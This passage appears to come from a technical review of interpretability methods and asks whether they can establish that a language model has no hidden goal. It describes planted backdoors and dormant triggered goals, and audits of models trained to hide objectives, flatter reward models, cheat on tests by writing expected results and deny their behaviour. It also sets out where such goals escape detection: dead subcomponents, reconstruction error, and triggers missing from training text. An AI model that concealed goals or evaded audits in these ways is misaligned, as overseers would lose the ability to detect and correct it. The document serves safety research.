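Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest a partial remedy. They remove a subcomponent from the full model, then remove the same one from a stripped-down model that contains only the important parts. If the damage is small in the full model but larger in the stripped-down one, the omitted parts probably include a backup that does the same job. They looked for subcomponents whose removal added less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence in the full model and more than 0.2 in the stripped-down one. The test found the planted backups. It found no sign of backups for numpy and pandas, but some preliminary evidence of them in the decomposition of CSS. It works for only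 a small fraction of subcomponents, because the comparison is meaningful only when the backup compensates almost completely.

Planted mechanisms can also be easier to find than natural ones. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter was unsure whether the method could separate two circuits that are both almost always active. Planting such a pair in a real language model would be a harder and more informative test than using another toy model in which each mechanism is rarely active.

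### Decomposing a random model

A decomposition method can also be tested on a network known to have learned nothing. The evaluator replaces the model's weights with random numbers, trains the same kind of decomposition on the randomized model and computes the same scores. If a score is about as good as it was for the original model, it can't be evidence that the decomposition found something the original model learned.

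In 2025, Heap and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders fitted to random and trained Pythia models of several sizes. In many settings, automated interpretability scores and reconstruction measures were similar for the two. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, and text is full of regularities, so a sparse autoencoder can learn a readable latent for a particular word. The latent does track that word, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned to do.

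This matters for weight decompositions because readable examples are a large part of their appeal. The Goodfire team ran the same kind of odd-one-out test as Cao and colleagues. When they ignored importances below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on activations, and better than transcoders trained on KL. This shows that the subcomponents respond to coherent kinds of text, but it doesn't by itself show that they carry out separate steps of the computation. A random-weight control would help to distinguish the two claims.

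Yan and colleagues used a related control for the parts themselves. They split a GPT-2 matrix along random directions, reproducing the matrix exactly, and compared this with their sparse split. The random split needed more connections to preserve the model's behaviour on a task. Both it and an ordinary singular value decomposition have zero error in the weights, so matching the weights perfectly isn't enough. A split with a smaller error in the weights can even preserve the model's behaviour less well. In a heavily sparsified version of their method, a split fitted only to the weights had a relative error of 0.37, compared with 0.42 for one fitted to real activations, but it harmed the model's predictions more.

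### Editing the model

Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to predict what will happen if they change it. The Goodfire team tried this with emoticons. It found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on the same characters elsewhere. The team changed what one of them writes so that the model would follow the first character with "o", making every emoticon a surprised face.

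If the subcomponent reads V and writes U, and u is the direction that makes "o" more likely, scaled to length one, the new matrix is

W′ = W − (U + αu)Vᵀ

This edit removes the original subcomponent and adds one that writes along u. The sign is negative because the subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. For example, with a reading of −2 and α = 3, the edit adds 6 units along u. On other text the reading is near zero, so little should change.

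The edit worked as predicted. The team compared it with LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a weight matrix. They used ordinary training on examples to teach the adapters to predict "o" after the first character and to leave the surrounding text alone. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

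The decomposition gave a usable edit, but training did at least as well when there were enough examples. The team describes the task as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. It is also not quite accurate to say that the adapters needed a few examples and the edit needed none, because the decomposition had already trained on billions of tokens and the team used the subcomponent's activity to choose the adapters' examples. However, this was the first editing method they tried, and a better choice of writing direction might disturb the later layer less.

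The emoticon edit is a fairly lenient test of the decomposition. It needs a reading direction that distinguishes emoticons from other text, and it overwrites the subcomponent's original output. A direction from a linear probe might also work, even if the model had no separate mechanism for emoticons.

Yan and colleagues edited GPT-2 small to favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is", using the reading direction of one unit from their own decomposition. For a comparable effect on the answer, this edit changed the model's output on seven unrelated prompts less than a rank-4 LoRA adapter or a randomly chosen unit did. But using the model's activation on the original prompt as the reading direction worked best, and this requires no decomposition, so a precise edit is possible without any knowledge of the mechanism.

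Rewiring existing parts is a harder test. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the numpy and pandas completions in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. They swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents in layer 9, adjusting the strengths to match. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. On most other text the KL divergence was below 0.1 nats, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. Training had not optimised for swaps, and these were the only two pairs they tried.

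The control was a decomposition trained on the two prompts alone. It reproduced the model's answers to them, but removing any of its subcomponents heavily changed the model's output on other text. With the targeted method, removing the subcomponents specific to either completion erased that completion and left output on other text almost unchanged, with a divergence below 0.01 nats. Both decompositions would have passed a test of output on the two prompts, and only the edits distinguished them.

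The main limitation is that memorised phrases are easy cases. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* reports similar success with another narrow set of facts, the sports played by two athletes. In the CSS decomposition, many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used for other languages, so removing all of them would damage much more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey had to pick out the CSS-specific ones by hand, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these harmed CSS without affecting other languages.

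Removing a correctly identified mechanism may have no effect if the model has a backup that does the same job. An evaluator who sees no effect should therefore test for a backup before deciding that the subcomponent was spurious.

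## Moving from a decomposition to a claim of absence

Suppose an analyst has trained a decomposition, checked it, and found no sign of the goal they were worried about. They would like to conclude that "this model has no goal of kind G", where G might be misleading the people who test it. That conclusion needs four conditions:

1. The decomposition covers all of the computation that could implement G.
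2. The search covers all of the inputs on which G could matter.
3. The analyst reads each part correctly.
4. If the model had G, the search would have found it.

The last condition goes beyond summarizing the others because it also covers an analyst who has the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. It is the easiest to test directly, because researchers can plant a goal in a model and see whether a search finds it. The four senses of "complete" from the start of the report all concern the first condition, so even a perfect decomposition would not show that the other three hold.

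The claim depends on all four being true. An analyst who is 90 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 66 percent sure of the conclusion.

The table applies the conditions to the main methods. It includes compact proofs, which use an understanding of a model's internals to prove a guarantee about its behaviour.

| Method | Computation | Inputs | Reading of parts | Would it find G? |
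|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard or gated dictionary | One place in the model, minus the reconstruction error | Text like the training text | Absorption can silence the relevant latent | Dictionaries added little in audits of planted goals |
| Matryoshka dictionary | Same, with a slightly larger error | Same | Less absorption of general concepts | Unknown |
| Dictionary trained on KL | Only what affects the output on the training text | Same | With KL alone, latents change with the seed | Unknown |
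| Adversarial parameter decomposition | Parts and remainder add up to the weights, but analysts rarely read the remainder or the dead parts | The weights apply to any input, but the importances were learned on the training text | Automated labels miss some roles | Unknown |
| Compact proof | The whole model | Every input in a stated set | Needs no labels | Only if someone can define G exactly and the bound is tight enough |

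### How much an average can hide

Developers usually report output faithfulness as an average, which puts only a weak limit on the worst tokens. If the average KL divergence is e, at most a fraction e/K of the tokens can have a divergence above K nats. KL divergence is never negative, so a larger fraction would push the average above e by itself.

The main run of the adversarial method ended with an average difference of 0.24 nats between the original and decomposed models under random masks. At that average, up to 4.8 percent of tokens (0.24/5) could differ by more than 5 nats. If the original model is certain of the next token, a difference of 5 nats means the decomposed model gives that token a probability of 0.7 percent. Under masks from a 20-step search for the worst case, the average was 0.83 nats, which raises the limit to about 17 percent of tokens.

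These are upper bounds, and the true shares are probably much lower. Anyone with the decomposition can measure the true shares by recording the whole distribution of divergences, including the extreme tail.

But the average is nearly useless for detecting that a decomposition has missed a rare goal. Suppose the model acts on a hidden goal at one token in a million, and the decomposition misses it completely, with a divergence of 10 nats at each of those tokens. This adds 0.00001 nats to the average, too little to notice next to 0.24. For the average alone to guarantee that at most one token in a million differs by more than 5 nats, it would have to be 0.000005 nats, about 48,000 times smaller than it was.

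### What silence on the training text shows

Suppose a part of the decomposition never fires on n tokens. If it fires independently at each token with probability p, the chance that it never fires is about e^(−pn). This is about 5 percent when pn is 3, so with 95 percent confidence p is below about 3/n.

The main run trained on 13.1 billion tokens. A part that never fired on any of them fires at a rate below 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per token, or about 230 times per trillion tokens. This bound is weaker than it looks.

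Tokens in the same text are not independent, since a goal that is active at one point in a conversation is probably active at others too. It is therefore safer to count texts than tokens. The run used about 25.6 million sequences of 512 tokens, so the bound becomes one sequence in 8.5 million. A trillion tokens could then include 230 sequences in which the part is active, with up to 512 active positions in each.

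The subcomponents that analysts set aside as dead may also have been active on some tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* counts a subcomponent as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million, and 28,940 of the 38,912 subcomponents did not meet that threshold. A subcomponent that is fully important at one token in two million would count as dead, even though that amounts to about 6,500 tokens in 13.1 billion.

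The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to text from the same distribution. The 67M-parameter model and its decomposition were both trained on the Pile, which contains little that resembles an AI agent managing a company's servers. If G depends on a password or a date that never occurs in the training text, its rate on that text is zero, regardless of its rate in use.

Rewording an input in fairly ordinary ways can also change which features an analyst sees. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences for five small open models and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. Replacing one word with a synonym left an average of about 11 to 18 of the 20 in place across layers, depending on the model and the type of dictionary. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 remained. In their main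 example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for biological cultures, but a reworded version activated features for workplace culture, so an auditor who read only the features would have stopped the first request and allowed the second.

The dictionary may not be at fault in every case, since some of the features probably changed because GPT-2 was doing something different. The model's own next-token prediction changed for 21 percent of the single-word replacements. Either way, if a feature is inactive on one wording of a scenario, an analyst conducting a search still has to try other wordings.

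Ladner and Althoff also try to cover many wordings at once. They define a region containing the activations for the different wordings, then use a verification program to prove a limit on the dictionary's error anywhere inside it. Retraining GPT-2's layer 6 dictionary to lower this limit cut it by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. The proofs treat each layer separately because the verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model.

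### Where a dormant goal would go

A dormant goal has no effect on the model's behaviour until some trigger appears. The loss functions suggest where each kind of decomposition would put such a goal, but this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and t. The value of a varies on ordinary text, while t is 0 throughout the training text and becomes 1 when the trigger appears. A later layer computes a + 5t, and a large result makes the model act on its hidden goal.

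Training does not reward any dictionary for learning a latent for t, because t is zero in every training activation. When the trigger appears, t ends up in the reconstruction error. If t is slightly above zero on ordinary text but has no effect there, squared error slightly rewards a dictionary for representing it, while KL alone does not.

A weight decomposition can't drop the 5, because the parts and the remainder have to add up to the original weights, which here are (1, 5). But there are several places to put it:

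- The decomposition could have one subcomponent (1, 0) and another (0, 5). The second is idle on all of the training text, so it counts as dead.
- It could have a single subcomponent (1, 5). This one is alive because of its first number, and its label will describe whatever a represents.
- It could have a subcomponent (1, 0) and leave (0, 5) in the weight remainder.

Suppose a network has a goal that the training text never triggers. A decomposition could put the weights that implement it in their own subcomponent, in a subcomponent that also does something else, or in the remainder. All three give the right output on the training text under any permitted mask. The penalty on the size of the remainder discourages the third, but no term in the loss favours the first over the second. The weights are still present, possibly inside a subcomponent that an analyst has already labelled as harmless.

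The remainder in the main run had an average squared entry of only 0.0000024, but a small average can again be consistent with a large component. In a matrix of 768 by 3,072 numbers, the squared entries would add up to about 5.7, enough for a single rank-one piece that scales inputs along one direction by 2.4. The same total could equally be harmless noise spread over the whole matrix. Computing the largest singular values of the remainder would show which it is and takes very little time.

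Analysts can also study the weights without a triggering input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calculates, for one attention layer, how strongly each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent at different distances between tokens. One pair stood out because it interacted strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones, suggesting that it makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the query half of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

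That is a good example of predicting behaviour from weights, but both halves of the pair were in use at more than 96 percent of tokens, so neither was dormant. The calculation also needs the text to determine the sign of each subcomponent's average activation at the places where that subcomponent is important. A dead subcomponent has few such places or none, so an analyst would have to try both signs. They would then have to work out what kind of input the subcomponent reads without any examples.

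### Labels that miss a role

Ten thousand subcomponents are too many to read by hand, so a language model usually writes a short label for each one, based on texts where it is active, and analysts search the labels. A wrong label can cause the search to miss a subcomponent even if the decomposition is perfect.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* mentions three subcomponents whose labels missed a role. Two are query subcomponents that tend to be active just after the first token of a text. Their role relates to position, which is hard to notice in a list of examples. The third, an MLP subcomponent in the pronoun example, matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, but its label left this out.

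The team found these cases while discussing a few hand-picked subcomponents, so they don't give an error rate. Two of the 13 subcomponents it lists from one attention layer had misleading labels. If even 2 percent of the 9,972 live subcomponents did, about 200 labels would be misleading. All three missed roles concern where the model is in a text or what it is about to do. A hidden goal might well be similar, since it concerns what the model will do, and the texts that activate it may share no obvious topic.

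Some behaviours may have no subcomponent of their own to label. The subcomponents that lead the model to write "his" after "The prince lost" are active in both male and female contexts, and using them on the "princess" prompt also produces "his". The team suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it. Someone who searched the labels for maleness could miss this mechanism. Similarly, if a model behaved deceptively by default and honestly only when it detected a test, someone looking for a "deception" subcomponent could fail to find one.

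Before relying on a part's label, an analyst can test whether it correctly predicts which inputs activate the part, including inputs the labelling model was not given, and what changes when the part is removed. This takes far more work than reading labels, so it makes sense to start with the parts that affect the outputs relevant to G.

### Dictionaries for rare concepts

General dictionaries can miss even familiar concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but researchers at Anthropic found latents for only about 60 percent of them in a dictionary with 34 million latents. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) use this example in *Resurrecting the Salmon* to argue for dictionaries that specialise in one subject.

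Researchers trained dictionaries on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At the same size and sparsity, these explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than published general-purpose dictionaries. The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict with linear regression, which suggests the medical dictionaries had learned many of the medical features the general ones missed. Developers can also change the loss to give more weight to the activations a dictionary reconstructs worst, which favours rare concepts within the chosen subject.

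An analyst can answer a narrower question much better with a specialised dictionary. If G is "give dangerous medical advice to a particular group of patients", a medical dictionary is a sensible choice. But the analyst has to guess the subject in advance and find text on which the relevant features are active. A dictionary trained on medical exams can't be expected to learn a goal that appears only when the model is writing code.

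*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a case where that text was available. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, a Mistral and a Qwen. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, the ancient theory of planetary epicycles, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers fitted a decoder on neutral text only, applied it to conversations that brought out each objective, and trained a second dictionary on what the decoder left unexplained. They then ranked the second dictionary's latents by how much more strongly they fired on those conversations than on ordinary ones. The top latents fired on phrases that named the objective, and their average activation was 5 to 22 times higher than on ordinary conversations.

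This supports the suspicion that a goal can be in the reconstruction error, and it shows how to recover one. But the researchers already had prompts that made each model act on its objective, and anyone reading the answers to such prompts would also see that the model keeps recommending mousse. The method is more useful for explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed than for showing that a model has no hidden behaviour.

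### Audits of models with planted goals

A more direct test is to plant a goal in a model, ask investigators who don't know the goal to find it, and count how often they succeed. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of pleasing the reward models used in training. Three of four teams discovered the objective in a blind test, and dictionaries were among their tools. This showed that such audits can work, but four teams are too few to tell how often they fail. With one failure in four, a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 to 81 percent.

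Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

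With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and used none of the target's internals. Dictionaries helped little on any type of target.

They did help in one case. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a dictionary, whose latents pointed it towards AI governance. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. In another case, the target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The dictionary gave evidence of this, showing latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

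The dictionary tool also showed latents from only one layer, on 50 general prompts, so a behaviour that depends on special circumstances might not have been active on any of them. A stronger investigator that chose its own prompts might learn more from the same dictionary.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking inside a model adds anything to asking it questions. They trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some versions explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

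For the models without explanations, the agent was right 75.0 percent of the time from the ten decisions alone, 74.9 percent with a dictionary, and 73.3 percent with circuit tracing based on transcoders. The best method, which traces how strongly each fact influences the answer, reached 79.7 percent. The dictionary's scores separated the facts the rule used from those it ignored no better than chance. Its latents reflected what the model had read about the car rather than how the model was deciding, and a search for a goal needs information about the decision.

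These results mostly concern ordinary published dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on the model's output, or weight decompositions, might do better because they are designed to capture what the model does with its activations, but that remains to be shown. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly helped auditing agents either.

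### Why a planted goal may be easier to find

How researchers plant a behaviour greatly affects how easy it is to find. Among Sheshadri and colleagues' models, the average success rate over all tools was 51.3 percent for one combination of training methods and 22.2 percent for another, although both were used to plant the same 14 behaviours.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for the obvious explanation, that some models show the behaviour more often. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average. They then had new models learn the quirk only from the first models' answers, and the identification rate fell to 16.3 percent.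 The rate was 5.6 percent for new models taught by a model that had learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

One possible reason is that researchers usually plant a quirk by training the model on a burst of artificial text about one subject, which leaves an unusual trace in the activations. Models that learned the quirk as part of normal post-training were among the hardest to interpret, and a goal that developed naturally over a long training run might be even harder to interpret. Dictionaries produced so little signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The best results generally needed a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted, and such a copy may not exist for a real goal.

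Other work suggests the same. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of how realistic a planted model is correlate with how easily auditors can find its behaviour, though the study can't show that realism is the cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with ones that arise naturally.

A hit rate therefore limits the miss rate only for goals like the planted ones, and the limit depends on how many goals were planted. By the same rule as for tokens, a search that finds all 14 independent planted goals could still miss about one in five goals of the same kind. Testing 56 models that share those 14 goals helps less than testing 56 different goals.

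To see what a clean search is worth, suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a model has G. The table shows the suspicion that should remain if the search finds nothing:

| Hit rate of the search | Where the hit rate comes from | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 58.0% | Best tool, Sheshadri and colleagues | 4.5% |
| 22.2% | Hardest group of models, Sheshadri and colleagues | 8.0% |
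| 5.6% | Hardest group of models, Szablewski and colleagues | 9.5% |

The calculation assumes that the search never raises a false alarm, which makes a clean result as informative as possible. Lowering the suspicion from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would require a hit rate of about 99.1 percent. To demonstrate that rate, the search would have to find roughly 330 independent planted goals without a miss, and those goals would have to resemble the real one.

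### Proofs and estimates of rare behaviour

A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each model's task is to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

The researchers first worked out how the models do this. The models attend mostly to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The researchers then wrote proofs that rely on this explanation and assume the worst about everything it leaves out. This assumption is similar to the worst-case masks of the adversarial method, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which a mask search can miss.

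There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running the model on all of them is also a proof. The other proofs use more understanding and much less computation:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each path through the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify how the paths combine | 2 million | 70.2% |
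| Replace two more parts with cheap approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

These figures, averaged over 151 models, show that understanding a model can make a proof millions of times shorter. But a guarantee of 95.3 percent isn't enough for a claim of absence, because it leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might do anything, and one input could be enough to trigger a dormant goal. Language models have too many possible inputs to run them all. The 67M-parameter model has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs of 512 tokens.

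Small errors also grow as a proof moves through the layers. If each layer adds an error of up to 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives, the bound on the error is 0.15 after four layers and 10.2 after ten. The actual errors might mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. If so, the noise from idle circuits, which makes worst-case masks so damaging, would also obstruct a proof.

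Attempts at larger models have fallen short of a full proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines, only in principle, how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers several layers at once. *BlockCert* (2025) combines error limits for the blocks of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. A computer has checked the rule for combining them, but the limits are measurements on sample text, so the result is not a proof about other text. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention that hold for small changes around one input. Full proof and verification methods for mechanisms still work only on small models, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes.

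A less demanding approach is to estimate how likely a behaviour is when it is too rare to show up in a sample. One method, importance sampling, oversamples inputs that make the behaviour more likely and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose an analyst draws each text a million times more often than it appears in normal use, and one in a thousand of the sampled texts produces the behaviour. In normal use, these texts would produce the behaviour at a rate of one in a billion inputs. The method only works if the analyst can find inputs that lead to the behaviour, and the estimate will be too low if the search misses some.

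Another method fits a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolates it to the range where the behaviour would occur. This doesn't require an example of the behaviour, but it assumes that rare cases follow the same pattern as common ones, which may not be true of a hidden trigger. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested this method and importance sampling on small transformers with up to four layers. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Their tests estimated how often a model would predict a particular token, which is much easier to define than pursuing a hidden goal. A proof that a model doesn't pursue a hidden goal would also need a definition of that behaviour.

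### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Some researchers have hoped that interpretability would be the one reliable way to detect a deceptive model, because such a model can fake its behaviour but not its internals. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued against this in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks current research is not on course to produce highly reliable detection by any method, whether based on internals or behaviour. Interpretability tools make errors and miss features, and nobody can be confident that they haven't overlooked something. He still wants people to use them, as one of several imperfect safeguards.

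Defenders of full reverse engineering accept much of the criticism of dictionaries, and see it as a reason to decompose the weights instead. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, parts that met all of the method's aims would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, if such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a trained network has a description that is both short and faithful. Parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If much of the computation consists of thousands of effects that each matter a little on every input, a faithful description may be too long for anyone to check, and a shorter one will omit some of those effects. The severe damage from longer mask searches and the errors that accumulate in compact proofs are both reasons to take this possibility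 seriously.

For the tools that exist now, Nanda has the stronger case. At the best hit rates in these audits, finding nothing reduces a suspicion by about half. The decomposition that comes closest to covering a whole model has been tried on one with 67 million parameters. Nobody knows how often either method misses goals that arise naturally. A model that concealed its goal could make all four conditions harder to meet.

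But the defenders are right that convincingly showing a dormant goal is absent would require analyzing the weights, because test prompts may never include the goal's trigger. The analysis would also have to account for the dead subcomponents and the remainder as carefully as for the parts in regular use.
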